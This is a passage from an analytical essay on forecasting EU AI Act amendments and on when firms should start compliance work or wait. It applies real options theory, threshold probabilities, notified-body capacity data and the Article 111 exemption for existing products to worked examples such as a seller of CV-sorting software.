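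The Brier score, where lower is better, has a milder version of the same problem. Giving every bill a 3.6% chance scores about 0.035, far better than the 0.25 from giving every bill a 50% chance. A model should get credit only for how much it improves on the constant 3.6% forecast.

Results for one legislature or stage do not carry over to another. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) predicts whether bills in US state legislatures will be considered by a full chamber. Nay's model predicts enactment, a later stage, so the accuracy of the two is not comparable. Neither model helps much with EU law, where legislators adopt most of what the Commission proposes and the open questions are when and in what form.

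### Models of EU bargaining

Political scientists have built bargaining models to predict what form EU laws will take. The best-known test of these models is *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book edited by Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König. The researchers asked experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 Commission proposals, placed each government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue, and compared the models' predictions with the final laws. Simple models that predict a compromise, weighted by each side's power and how much it cares, did better than models built on the formal voting rules, but even the better models' predictions were often far from the final law.

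The AI omnibus provides a small test of the simplest version, which predicts the midpoint between the two legislators' positions. The Parliament wanted existing generators to mark AI-made content by 2 November 2026, and the Council wanted 2 February 2027. The midpoint is 18 December, 16 days after the final deadline of 2 December. On a scale from 0 (the Parliament's date) to 100 (the Council's date), the prediction was 50 and the outcome was 33, an error of 17 points. Averaging in the position of the Commission, which also wanted February, moves the prediction to 67 and doubles the error.

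The method would have failed on the product dispute. The Parliament wanted to move all twelve product laws in one section of the Act to another, the Council wanted to move none, and they agreed to move one. If each law counts equally, the result is 8 on the scale, and the midpoint is off by 42 points. But counting laws equally is crude, because the Council also accepted delegated acts for the other eleven. A researcher who gave that concession more weight would report a smaller error, and making such choices is much of the work of building these models.

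Bargaining models also assume that there will be a deal. They would not have shown on 29 April whether it would come before August.

### AI forecasters

The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* describes an early test that compared a bot with the Metaculus crowd on 177 past events and limited the bot to articles published before a given date. By 2026, the best AI systems were competing with strong human forecasters in general contests. Those contests mix laws with elections, wars, prices and much else, so an overall score could hide weak results on legislation.

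Some forecasting contests include a question on AI law, such as *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* in one that was open to bots in 2026. But an executive order needs only the president's signature, so even a correct answer would be weak evidence that someone can forecast Congress, and it would come from a single question.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests language models by having them estimate the probability that each of 99 AI bills would pass. The estimates came from single models and from groups of eight AI agents that conferred for three rounds. The prompt included a summary of the bill, its main provisions, the historical US enactment rate of 14 in 558 (2.5%), and in some cases up to eight earlier events in the bill's history. If the 99 bills passed at that rate, only two or three would become law, and the comparison between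 methods would depend on those few bills. Giving every bill a 2.5% chance would then produce a Brier score of about 0.024.

The study's more striking figure, an agreement of 0.77 for one model against 0.39 for a trivial baseline, measures judgments of whether a policy helps or hurts particular groups, not predictions of laws. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses language models to imitate the votes of individual members. For the AI omnibus, the vote would have been the easy part to predict, because it was lopsided and the main uncertainty was whether negotiators would produce a text to vote on.

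A company can test an AI system's forecasts at little expense. It can ask the system for dated probabilities on the bills it follows, store them before the outcomes are known, and later compare their scores with those of a fixed base rate and its own lawyers' forecasts. Testing on old bills is less reliable because the system's training data may include the outcomes.

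## When waiting for the final text pays

On 29 April 2026, a seller of CV-sorting software could reasonably have put the chance of a timely postponement at about 68%. That was high enough to justify stopping preparations for August if being wrong would do little harm, but far too low if being wrong would keep the product off the market for months. Economists analyse such choices using real options theory, which puts a value on being able to decide later.

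### Where the value of waiting comes from

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a company that can build a factory or redesign a product can pay for the project now or wait to see whether it still looks worthwhile. Once it pays, it can't get the money back, and it loses the chance to decide with better information. The value of that chance is called the option value of waiting.

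Waiting has this value only if the company cannot recover the cost of its investment, time will resolve some of the uncertainty, and the company is free to postpone. Pindyck (1990) says in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending has these features. A company that could resell its equipment at full price, or that expected to learn nothing new, would have no reason to wait.

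McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, use the example of a government planning a canal through the Everglades, the wetlands in Florida. If it builds the canal, it can't restore the ecology afterwards. If it postpones, it can still build later. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin, and the paper derives how large the margin should be. With a fixed cost *F*, the investor should go ahead once the benefits reach

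*F* × *ε* / (*ε* − 1)

where *ε* is the positive solution of *r* = ½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) + *αε*. Here *r* is the interest rate, *α* is the expected yearly growth of the benefits and *σ*² is their yearly variance, a measure of how unpredictable they are. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth and a variance of 0.02 (a typical yearly swing of about 14%), *ε* is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the benefits are expected to shrink by 5% a year, *ε* rises to about 6.3 and the benefits need to be only 1.19 times the cost. There is less reason to wait when the opportunity is wasting away.

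The doubling result does not apply to compliance because McDonald and Siegel assume that benefits change from day to day like a share price, whereas a legal duty stays the same until legislators change it.

A version that suits a pending law better comes from Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows that an investor should commit now only if

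cost of delay > chance that news will reveal the commitment as a mistake × expected size of the mistake

Investors have reason to wait for news only if it might make them regret having committed. If the news favours the project, an investor who waited can go ahead then, having lost only the cost of the delay. A company facing a draft law therefore has reason to put off work on a duty if legislators might remove that duty. The chance that they will add other duties is no reason to put off work the company will need in any case.

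Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought together the research on investment under uncertainty in a 1994 book that became the standard reference. Tuthill (2008), in *Investment in Electricity Generation Under Emissions Price Uncertainty*, explains the book's main idea that an investor should count the lost chance to wait as a cost of investing, along with the purchase price. Tuthill applied this to an electricity company that had to replace an old coal plant by a deadline, with either another coal plant or a cleaner one, without knowing the future price of carbon permits. Uncertainty delayed investment even when the government had fixed the cap on emissions for good, and delayed it longer when the government could still change the cap.

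### The threshold probability

Suppose a rule will soon apply, but legislators may change it first. Complying now costs *K*. If the company waits and the rule takes effect on schedule, the company pays *K* plus a late-compliance loss *L*, which covers rushed work, lost sales and fines. If legislators change the rule, the company pays a different amount, *K′*, at a later date. Money spent later costs less in today's terms, so *K′* is multiplied by a discount factor *b*, the present value of one euro spent at that date.

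If *p* is the chance that legislators change the rule in time, the expected cost of waiting is

(1 − *p*)(*K* + *L*) + *p* × *bK′*

Waiting is cheaper when this is less than *K*. Rearranging gives

*p* > *p\** = *L* / (*K* + *L* − *bK′*)

Waiting costs less than complying now when the probability of a rule change, *p*, is above the threshold *p\**. This is the same as saying that *p*(*K* − *bK′*) > (1 − *p*)*L*. The left side is the saving from waiting if the rule changes, and the right side is the loss if it does not, each weighted by its probability. This is Bernanke's rule for a single decision with two outcomes.

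Suppose complying now costs €1 million, being late costs an extra €600,000, and the discount factor is 0.9. That factor is equivalent to an interest rate of about 8% a year over a 16-month delay.

- If only the date moves, the later cost is still €1 million, and *p\** = 0.6 / (1.0 + 0.6 − 0.9) = 0.86.
- If the duties also shrink, so that the later cost is €700,000, *p\** = 0.6 / (1.0 + 0.6 − 0.63) = 0.62.

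If only the date moves, waiting saves €100,000, all of it from paying later, and risks €600,000. The company therefore needs odds of at least six to one in favour of a postponement. If the duties also shrink, waiting could save €370,000, and the company can accept much worse odds.

A 68% forecast of postponement leads to opposite decisions in these two cases. If only the date would change, waiting has an expected cost of €1.124 million, which is €124,000 more than complying now. If the duties would also shrink by 30%, the expected cost of waiting falls to about €940,000, which is €60,000 less than complying now. For the seller of CV-sorting software, the AI omnibus was closer to the first case because it moved the date and left most of the high-risk requirements alone. On these figures, the seller should have kept preparing in April 2026 even though it expected a postponement. Once the postponement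 came, preparing would have cost it about €100,000 more than waiting, a reasonable amount to pay to avoid a 32% risk of losing €600,000.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much it costs to be late:

| Late-compliance loss | Only the date moves | Duties also shrink by 30% | Rule is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 50% | 21% | 9% |
| €300,000 | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| €600,000 | 86% | 62% | 38% |
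| €1,200,000 | 92% | 76% | 55% |

A postponement alone seldom justifies waiting unless being late costs little, and the case for waiting weakens as the expected postponement gets shorter. For a four-month extension like the one for marking AI-generated content, the discount factor at the same interest rate is about 0.97, and the threshold for a company with €600,000 at risk rises to 96%. At a zero interest rate, the threshold would be 100%, because paying the same bill later would save nothing.

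A company that is unsure which changes legislators will make can use the average later cost. Suppose that, if legislators act, there is a 70% chance they only move the date and a 30% chance they also cut the cost to €700,000. The average later cost is then €910,000, and the threshold is 77%.

Complying later can cost less even if the legal text does not change, because by then a company may have a harmonised standard to follow. But it should weight that saving by the chance that the standard will be ready in time, and the AI Act's standards have been late so far.

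### When early work has to be redone

The formula assumes that work done now would also satisfy the changed rule. If it would not, a company that complies early faces a second bill. Let *R* be the cost of adapting the early work to the new text. The threshold becomes

*p\** = *L* / (*K* + *L* − *b*(*K′* − *R*))

With a later cost of €1 million and €300,000 of rework, the threshold is 62%, the same as when the duties shrink by €300,000. If the early work would be useless under the new text, *R* equals *K′* and the threshold falls to *L* / (*K* + *L*), or 38%. The company would then pay for the new version whether or not it waited, so waiting would save the whole cost of the first version.

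Companies should therefore check which parts of the text are still in dispute. During the April 2026 dispute over machinery, a manufacturer could not be sure that documents prepared for the AI Act would also satisfy the machinery law. The dispute posed much less risk to the seller of CV-sorting software, since any likely deal would keep its duties under the AI Act. Although both companies faced the same 68% forecast, the manufacturer had a better reason than the seller to hold back some of its work.

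### Waiting a few days for important news

The threshold formula weighs complying now against waiting until the law changes or the deadline passes. A company can also wait for a shorter time and then decide again, and Bernanke's rule applies to each of these shorter delays.

Suppose that on 27 April, the day before the failed trilogue, the seller is deciding whether to wait two weeks for a deal, and that waiting would add €20,000 to the cost of being ready by August. Suppose also that there is an even chance of a deal in that time, and that a deal would make the postponement almost certain. If the postponement would be worth €100,000 to a company that had not yet started the work, the expected gain from waiting is about 0.5 × €100,000 = €50,000, which is more than the €20,000 cost. The seller should therefore wait for the result, though it should not plan to wait until August.

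In another illustrative case, if the next meeting were two months away and the delay cost €80,000, the same even chance of a deal would not justify waiting. Managers therefore need to know when news is due as well as what it might be. Each extra week usually costs more as the deadline approaches, because staff have to work faster and have less room for mistakes.

### Stokey's pause and catch-up

When many companies face the same uncertain reform, their separate decisions to wait can produce a general halt followed by a rush. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that knows the date of a tax change but not the new rate. The firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new shops, that only it can use. It cannot change a project's scale after building it, but it can save both projects and cash for later.

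Her main result is that the firm always stops investing for some time before the change, unless the new tax rate is certain. This holds even if the new rate is likely to be lower.

The proof compares a small saving from holding some projects back with an even smaller loss. A project's cost rises faster than its scale, so building projects at similar scales is cheapest. A firm that builds just before the tax change has to guess the right scale, then builds at a different scale once it knows the rate. If it holds some projects back, it can even out the scales and reduce the total cost.

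The number of projects held back and the saving are both proportional to the length of the pause. The lost revenue is proportional to the square of the length, because a longer pause holds back more projects and delays each one longer. Halving the pause therefore halves the saving but cuts the lost revenue to a quarter, so a short enough pause must save more than it loses.

How long a firm pauses investment depends mainly on how different the possible outcomes are. If the possible tax rates are close together, the firm pauses only briefly. If the reform is still far off, it keeps investing and pauses nearer the date.

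In Stokey's example, the tax rate is 25% and will change in six months, with a 55% chance that it will fall to 15% and a 45% chance that it will rise to 35%. The firm stops investing for the entire six months, while its equipment wears out at 15% a year. At first it pays its spare cash to shareholders, but after about six weeks it starts saving for the projects it has put off.

When the new rate is announced, the firm invests in a burst. If the rate has fallen, the firm wants to build on a larger scale than its savings allow, so it finishes some projects a little later, using its earnings. If the rate has risen, the firm builds all the stored projects on a smaller scale and returns the leftover cash to shareholders.

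Being able to store projects gives the firm about 91% of what it would gain from knowing the new rate in advance, but Stokey notes that this gain is small in the example. A firm can rationally stop all investment for half a year to get a modest benefit, so a dramatic halt in spending is not evidence that a pending rule would be very costly.

Compliance work does not fit the model perfectly. In the model, a firm can carry out six months of stored projects in a day, but a company cannot finish six months of testing that quickly, however much cash it has saved. The model also has no deadline after which continuing to operate becomes illegal. It is therefore a better guide to when companies might hold back new products than to when they should start a legally required assessment.

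Waiting also depends on rivals being unable to take the firm's projects. If several firms could use the same opportunity, they would race to be first, and none would wait. Stokey expects longer delays in industries whose products differ a lot. A company with an unusual product may lose few customers by waiting for the final text, but one of ten companies selling similar chatbots could lose many.

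Some evidence from outside the model supports the pause. Stokey cites a 2012 cross-country study by Julio and Yook, which found that companies invest substantially less in election years. But research on uncertainty and the wider economy is mixed, with some studies finding large effects on investment and others small ones.

### When a change could come at any time

A company may not know when legislators will act. Stokey also studies this case, using a tax change that has the same chance of arriving at every moment. If that chance is high enough, the firm still stores some projects and cash. If it is very low, the firm stores nothing and carries on almost as usual. Bernanke similarly concluded that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to be reduced soon.

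Suppose that postponing a product costs a company €20,000 a month in lost profit, and that knowing the final rule would save it €200,000 in redesign. If the chance that the rule becomes final is *q* each month, the average wait is 1/*q* months. Ignoring interest, waiting pays only if €20,000 / *q* is less than €200,000, so *q* must be above 10%.

The data omnibus falls well short of that. If a law has an even chance of passing by the middle of 2028, the monthly chance is a little under 4%, and the true chance is lower at first because the Parliament has no mandate. At 4%, the average wait is 25 months and costs €500,000, far more than the €200,000 saved. The AI omnibus was different because it had to pass before 2 August 2026 to have its intended effect, so companies knew roughly when they would learn the outcome.

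Uncertainty can even speed up investment. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) point out that tax rates usually stay the same for years and then jump, while prices move all the time. In their model, uncertain prices delay investment, but uncertain taxes speed it up. A likely reason is that a firm that benefits from a favourable rule has an incentive to use it before it disappears.

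Whether companies hurry or wait depends on how a rule change would treat existing projects. *Sequential investment in renewable energy technologies under policy uncertainty* (Sendstad and Chronopoulos, 2020) describes a 2015 study by Boomsma and Linnerud of subsidies that a government might withdraw. Investors built sooner to secure the subsidy if the withdrawal would affect only new projects, but later if it would also affect existing ones. The AI Act's exemption for products already on the market resembles the first case.

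Sendstad and Chronopoulos calculated the size of the second effect for offshore wind turbines. They assumed a subsidy of 30% on top of the electricity price, which the government might withdraw permanently, even from turbines already running. When they raised the rate of withdrawal from zero to 0.12 a year, or about once in eight years on average, the electricity price needed to justify building rose by 14%. Doubling the rate to 0.24 raised the required price by only another 3%. The costs and output came from industry data, but most of the other inputs were stylised assumptions, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

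### What an uncertain rule cost coal plants

The best estimate of what such uncertainty costs companies comes from a US rule on toxic air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012 and required coal plants to comply by 2015, though many received extensions to 2016. Several states challenged the rule in court, so owners had to choose between installing expensive equipment and closing plants before they knew whether the courts would uphold it.

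Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2024), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, used coal plant owners' decisions to estimate how likely the owners thought it was that a federal mercury rule would be enforced. Some states already had their own mercury rules, which faced little legal risk. The researchers compared closures and equipment purchases in those states with decisions made under the federal rule, allowing for other differences between the plants. In their model, doubts about enforcement explained any greater hesitation among owners facing the federal rule.

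The estimated chance that owners gave to enforcement was close to 100% in 2012, 74% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It returned to nearly 100% in 2015, when the court told the agency to justify the rule better but left it in force. Owners closed plants or bought equipment more often in 2012 and 2015 than in 2013 and 2014. This looks a lot like the pause and catch-up in Stokey's model, although here owners had to act before a deadline.

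Coal plant owners had good reason to hesitate. In the model, complying with the federal rule costs $883 million per generating unit and closing one costs $327 million, while the average unit earned about $17 million a year. Of the 183 units studied, 69 had closed by 2016 and only 14 had installed the equipment. Cheap natural gas was also hurting coal plants, so the rule was not the only cause of the closures.

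The researchers then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned in 2012 whether the rule would be enforced. They kept the chance of enforcement at its average of 79% and changed only when owners found out. Early certainty raised the industry's expected profits by $1.39 billion, or 2.1%. About half of the gain came from lower spending on equipment and half from lower closure costs.

Early certainty also kept more plants open, although uncertainty is supposed to delay irreversible decisions. Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain this with two imaginary plants, each with a 50% chance of having to buy $200 million of equipment. The first expects profits of $150 million before that cost. If it must decide before the court rules, it stays open, because its expected profit is $150 million − $100 million = $50 million. If the court rules first, the plant closes half the time. The second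 plant expects profits of only $50 million before the equipment cost. It closes if it must decide before the ruling, but stays open half the time if it can wait.

Knowing the ruling in advance is worth $25 million to each plant, but it makes the first more likely to close and the second less likely. Many real plants, like the second, were close to closing. In the simulation, keeping more of them open increased sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6%, causing an estimated $652 million to $1.776 billion in damage. The public may therefore have lost more than the industry gained from certainty. Any calculation of a company's option value likewise leaves out the effects on the people a rule protects.

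The estimates of what owners believed are imprecise. The 43% figure has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been 30% or 60%. The method also assumes that owners responded sensibly to the odds, so it can't be used to test whether they did. Still, the estimates suggest how quickly a rule's prospects can seem to change. The perceived chance of enforcement fell by more than half in two years and recovered in one.

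### Deciding without knowing the odds

One objection to the threshold formula is that managers cannot know *p*. Nobody can check whether the right forecast on 29 April 2026 was 68% or 55%, and few companies have a forecasting record good enough to distinguish between the two.

However, a company only needs to know whether the probability of a postponement is above or below the threshold. If its managers' estimates range from 40% to 75% and the threshold is 86%, the company should comply now, because every estimate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 62%, the estimates fall on both sides of it and could support either decision.

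Small errors near the threshold are not very expensive. In the example with lighter duties, each percentage point between the true probability and the threshold changes the expected cost by €9,700. If a company waits because it believes the chance is 68%, its expected cost is about €67,000 higher than if it had complied when the true chance is 55%, and about €212,000 higher when it is 40%. Managers can therefore use a rough estimate, but they should not let an optimistic headline move it by 30 points.

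It may be more useful to improve the inputs other than the forecast. A company can ask an assessor for a quote, check which contracts depend on compliance, and estimate how many weeks of sales it would lose. In the table of thresholds, reducing the late-compliance loss from €600,000 to €300,000 lowers the threshold for lighter duties from 62% to 45%, so an afternoon spent checking that loss could improve the decision more than another week spent refining the forecast.

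### Waiting as an excuse

Managers can also justify doing nothing by saying they are keeping their options open. Postponing the work reduces this year's spending, while any resulting loss may fall on next year's budget or on someone else's.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) is an investor's model of when companies should adopt AI. It repeats Adner and Levinthal's (2004) warning that a series of decisions is a real option only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a genuine choice to make at that point. For compliance, the right to act later is credible only if the company will still have enough time and staff to do the work. A company that needs five months to prepare, for example, can't wait until two months before the deadline to start.

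A company that chooses to wait should therefore write down what it is waiting for and when it will stop waiting. In late April 2026, the seller of CV-sorting software might have written, "If there is no deal by Friday 15 May, we will start the full assessment on Monday 18 May." It could also have reserved the money and named the person responsible. Without a date and a budget, the team may wait for the next meeting each time talks fail.

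### Compliance is a legal duty

A more basic objection is that meeting a binding requirement is a legal duty, whereas the investor in McDonald and Siegel's theory is free never to build the project. A company that keeps selling a product without meeting the requirement is breaking the law and may harm people. Including fines in *L* makes breaking the law look like an acceptable choice when the fines are low enough.

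The formula still works if every choice in it is lawful. A company that waits can plan to take the product off the market on the application date and keep it off until it complies. *L* then consists of lost sales and the extra cost of hurrying. It doesn't include fines, because the company never sells an unlawful product. If the CV-sorting software earns €150,000 a month and the company would need four more months to finish the work, the lost sales alone come to €600,000, the figure in the main example.

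A company can also use this approach to tell when it should not wait. A supplier may be unable to withdraw a product because customers rely on it daily or a contract requires the supplier to keep it running. If the supplier cannot lawfully keep providing the product after the deadline without complying, it should start compliance work early enough to finish on time, however likely a postponement is.

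Companies cannot postpone complying with rules that already apply, such as the GDPR, because they expect Parliament to loosen them. A developer can still delay building a product that would be legal only under the data omnibus, and the formulas above can help it decide how long to wait.

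## Why it can pay to act before the rule is settled

Waiting for news helps a company only if the news arrives in time to act on. If compliance takes *m* months, the company has to decide *m* months before the deadline to be ready on time, and anything it learns later comes too late for that decision.

A seller of CV-sorting software that needed five months to prepare for 2 August 2026 had to start by 2 March. The Parliament and the Council adopted their mandates later that month, so the best early evidence of a postponement came after the seller had to decide. A seller that needed eight months had to start by 2 December 2025, 13 days after the Commission published its proposal.

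The loss from complying late is close to zero until the decision date, then grows with each month of delay. If the work takes *m* months and the company starts with only *n* months left, its product is off the market for *m* − *n* months. For a product that earns €150,000 a month, starting on 2 May instead of 2 March costs €300,000 in lost sales if the deadline holds.

The same calculation works for the AI Act's new dates:

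| Time needed | Latest start, stand-alone systems (2 December 2027) | Latest start, AI in products (2 August 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 June 2027 | 2 February 2028 |
| 12 months | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| 18 months | 2 June 2026 | 2 February 2027 |
| 24 months | 2 December 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

A company that needs 18 months for a stand-alone system had to start eight weeks before the law that set its deadline took effect.

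Companies say they need at least 12 months once the standards are final, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, as cited by the blog Shadow AI Watch. The figure is second-hand, and companies that wanted a delay had a reason to give a long estimate. But only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. If 12 months is about right, companies that wait for the complete set will miss the December 2027 deadline.

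### Scarce assessment bodies

The seller of CV-sorting software can carry out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems that may need an outside assessor. Many regulated products also need one. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale, and a manufacturer cannot shorten the wait for an assessment by hiring more engineers.

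Medical devices give the best available indication of how long this takes. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies in the field. Among those that had issued certificates covering both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, 51% said a new certificate took 13 to 18 months and 31% said 19 to 24. These times start when the manufacturer and notified body sign a contract. Reaching that point takes up to two months in 65% of cases and more than three months in about 18%. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association, Team-NB, found similar times, with 48% of answers at 13 to 18 months. The two surveys cover mostly the same organisations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

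Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 bodies told the Austrian institute that more than half the files they receive are complete. New EU time limits may also shorten it. A guide by the consultancy I3CGlobal, *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, lists maximum times for each step, totalling 260 days if the steps follow one another.

Bodies that assess AI in medical devices also need authorisation under the AI Act. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement on the May 2026 deal, said that this authorisation process might not begin until early 2027. That would leave about 18 months to authorise the bodies and assess all the products. The final law temporarily allows bodies already authorised under a product law, such as the medical devices regulation, to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026.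 That permission ends on 27 January 2028, six months before the duties begin. An assessment that starts in January 2027 and takes 13 months would finish just after that date, so the manufacturer's assessor would need authorisation under the AI Act by then.

Some assessors may never apply for designation under the AI Act. According to *Euro Convergence*, a conference report from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, a Philips manager said that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested. Taylor (2025) had already reported in *Euro Roundup* Team-NB's warning that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Prighter, at least requires governments to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before its main duties start.

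A postponement can make the later shortage of assessors worse. In an earlier round of its survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of 52 bodies had manufacturers asking to submit their files late. Team-NB's members cut their own assessment staff by 8% in 2025 and their subcontractors by 21%. The association said submissions were still falling and that training one person takes 12 to 18 months, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. If AI manufacturers also use their extra year to hold back files, fewer assessors may be available when they all apply in 2028, and a manufacturer that applies early avoids that queue.

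### Starting a long approval when the future is unclear

Greater uncertainty can be a reason to start an approval process sooner. *Environmental Impact Assessment and Investment under Uncertainty* (Saphores, Gravel and Bernard, 2003) studies a power line that Hydro-Québec, Quebec's provincially owned utility, wanted to build to Ontario so it could import electricity when it was cheap and export it when prices were high. The project first needed an environmental review, which could take two years and cost about C$2 million. Construction would take another two years and cost C$185 million. The paper assumes a 50% chance of approval and, in its main case, that approval lasts seven years.

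If revenues grew at a known rate, the paper's formula implies that the company should start the review once the line could earn about C$21 million a year. Greater uncertainty always raises the revenue needed to justify construction. If the approval never expires, the formula gives about C$31 million a year at 20% yearly volatility and about C$49 million at 40%. The revenue needed to justify starting the review first rises and then falls as uncertainty grows, but if the approval never expires, it falls over the whole range the researchers tested.

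The review costs about 1% as much as the line, and it gives the company the right to build later. If revenues collapse, the company loses C$2 million. If they soar, it can start building without waiting two years for permission. More volatile revenues raise the possible gain without raising the possible loss.

In this model, revenue is uncertain, so the model fits a manufacturer unsure of demand for its product better than one unsure of the law's final text. A change in the text could make a certificate useless, much like an approval that expires early. In the model, when approvals last for less time, the company waits for higher revenues before applying. Applying early makes most sense when the requirements are nearly settled and only the date or the market is in doubt.

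### Doing the common work first

Some work is necessary under every likely version of a rule. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* includes a list of such work from the compliance vendor AscentAI: making an inventory of AI systems, classifying their uses, identifying the rules that apply and assigning someone to each. The list is sensible, though vendors benefit when companies start early. A seller of CV-sorting software could also prepare most of its technical documentation, since the AI omnibus left those requirements largely unchanged.

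Take the earlier example in which complying now costs €1 million, being late costs another €600,000, and a rule change would both postpone the duties and make them 30% cheaper. Waiting was the cheaper choice if the chance of a change was above 62%. Now suppose the company first spends €100,000 on the common work. It has €900,000 of work left and, because it has done the slowest part, would lose only €200,000 by being late. If the rule changes, the remaining work costs €600,000, or €540,000 after discounting. In millions of euros, the threshold for postponing the rest is

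0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2 − 0.54) = 0.36

The threshold falls from 62% to 36% because the first stage cuts the possible loss by two-thirds but barely reduces the amount waiting could save, from €370,000 to €360,000.

At the 68% chance of a timely postponement estimated for late April 2026, the expected costs are:

| Plan | Only the date moves | Duties also shrink by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything now | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
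| Do nothing yet | €1,124,000 | €940,000 |
| Do the common work, then wait | €1,003,000 | €819,000 |

If the duties shrink, staging is clearly the cheapest plan. If only the date moves, staging costs about the same as doing everything now and far less than doing nothing.

If the rule changes, doing the first stage early costs the company only the €10,000 it would have saved by paying the €100,000 later. If the rule does not change, doing it early saves €400,000. Starting early is therefore worthwhile unless the company is about 98% sure the rule will change. This result does not depend much on the assumed €400,000 either. At a 68% chance of a change, the first stage is worth doing early if it reduces the late-compliance loss by at least about €21,000.

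The case for acting early is weaker if legislators might drop the rule, because the €100,000 could be wasted. On the same figures, the first stage is worth doing only if the chance of that is below 80%. The first stage also has to leave the company better prepared, and an inventory that nobody updates will not save any time later.

Tewari reaches a similar result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, running a pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, and uncertainty alone is not enough reason to run one. He also finds that full commitment makes more sense when a company can easily upgrade what it installs, which is another reason to keep compliance records in a general form.

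### Products already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act gives companies a different reason to move early. A company that launches a product before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without following them until it significantly changes the design. Later units need no new certificate, though the Act's prohibitions still apply to them.

It is less clear which updates end the exemption. The article refers to "significant changes", but the law's explanatory text first says the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", then says a significant change ends it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, repeats both phrases. Fixing a bug probably wouldn't end the exemption, but replacing the model that ranks the applicants probably would.

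The exemption is worth more the longer the product can stay the same. Suppose compliance would cost €1 million and the interest rate is 8%. A seller that launches just before the deadline and makes a significant change six months later saves about €38,000 by paying later. If it can put off the change for three years, it saves about €206,000, and if it never changes the design, it saves the whole €1 million.

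The 2024 Act already exempted existing systems, and the omnibus made that exemption more valuable by postponing the application date. Under the old schedule, a hiring tool ready for sale in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it can be exempt, as can every other stand-alone system launched in the 16 extra months. A company that had planned to launch in January 2028 also has a reason to launch a few weeks earlier, if hurrying costs less than the exemption is worth.

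The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called the provision "a loophole" in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Years after the rules began to apply, applicants could then still face an exempt system at one employer and a fully assessed one at another.

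Legislators defended the exemption by writing that providers need enough time to adapt and need to know which rules cover systems they have already sold. Without an exemption, a company might have to withdraw a product that was legal at launch while customers are still under contract. Applying the exemption by type and model also avoids treating two identical copies differently because the company sold one a day later.

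This is a good argument for a transition period but not for an unlimited one. Legislators set an end date for systems used by public authorities, and the EU's medical device rules set end dates for older certificates. Legislators could have done the same for private employers and banks. Lagodinsky's most important criticism, that the exemption can last forever, is therefore hard to answer.

### Rushes before a deadline

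When many companies expect a worse rule, they may all invest at once. Maoz and Ruble (2025), in *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*, give examples from energy. US wind power took 25 years to reach its first 10 gigawatts, but grew from 50 to 60 gigawatts in five months of 2012, as companies hurried to qualify for a tax credit that was due to expire. In Belgium, households installed solar panels in bursts just before each subsidy cut.

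Their model has many small firms selling the same product. Each can enter the market at a cost *k* and cannot leave. With a yearly operating cost *c*, an interest rate *r* and demand that grows by *μ* a year on average, firms enter when the price reaches

*P\** = [*β* / (*β* − 1)] × (*r* − *μ*) × (*k* + *c*/*r*)

where *β* is a number above 1 that gets closer to 1 as demand becomes less predictable. When the government withdraws a subsidy, *k* rises, and so does the price at which new firms enter. Firms already in the market can therefore expect fewer new rivals and higher prices. Others see this coming and rush in beforehand, until the extra supply has pushed the price down far enough to remove any unusual profit. After the rush, firms enter gradually again, at a slower pace than before.

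Firms rush to enter before the policy changes even if the new cost will also fall on existing firms, though the rush is smaller than if they were exempt. The rush is larger when the policy change is bigger or demand is less predictable, and smaller when firms are unsure what the new policy will be. It brings investment forward but leaves society worse off.

The AI Act's application date resembles the end of a subsidy because a company that launches a high-risk system after it faces an extra cost. Existing products are exempt, which should increase the rush to launch before the date, though doubts about whether the date will stay at December 2027 should reduce it. On this reasoning, companies selling similar hiring tools might all launch in the autumn of 2027 and lose much of what they save on compliance to competition.

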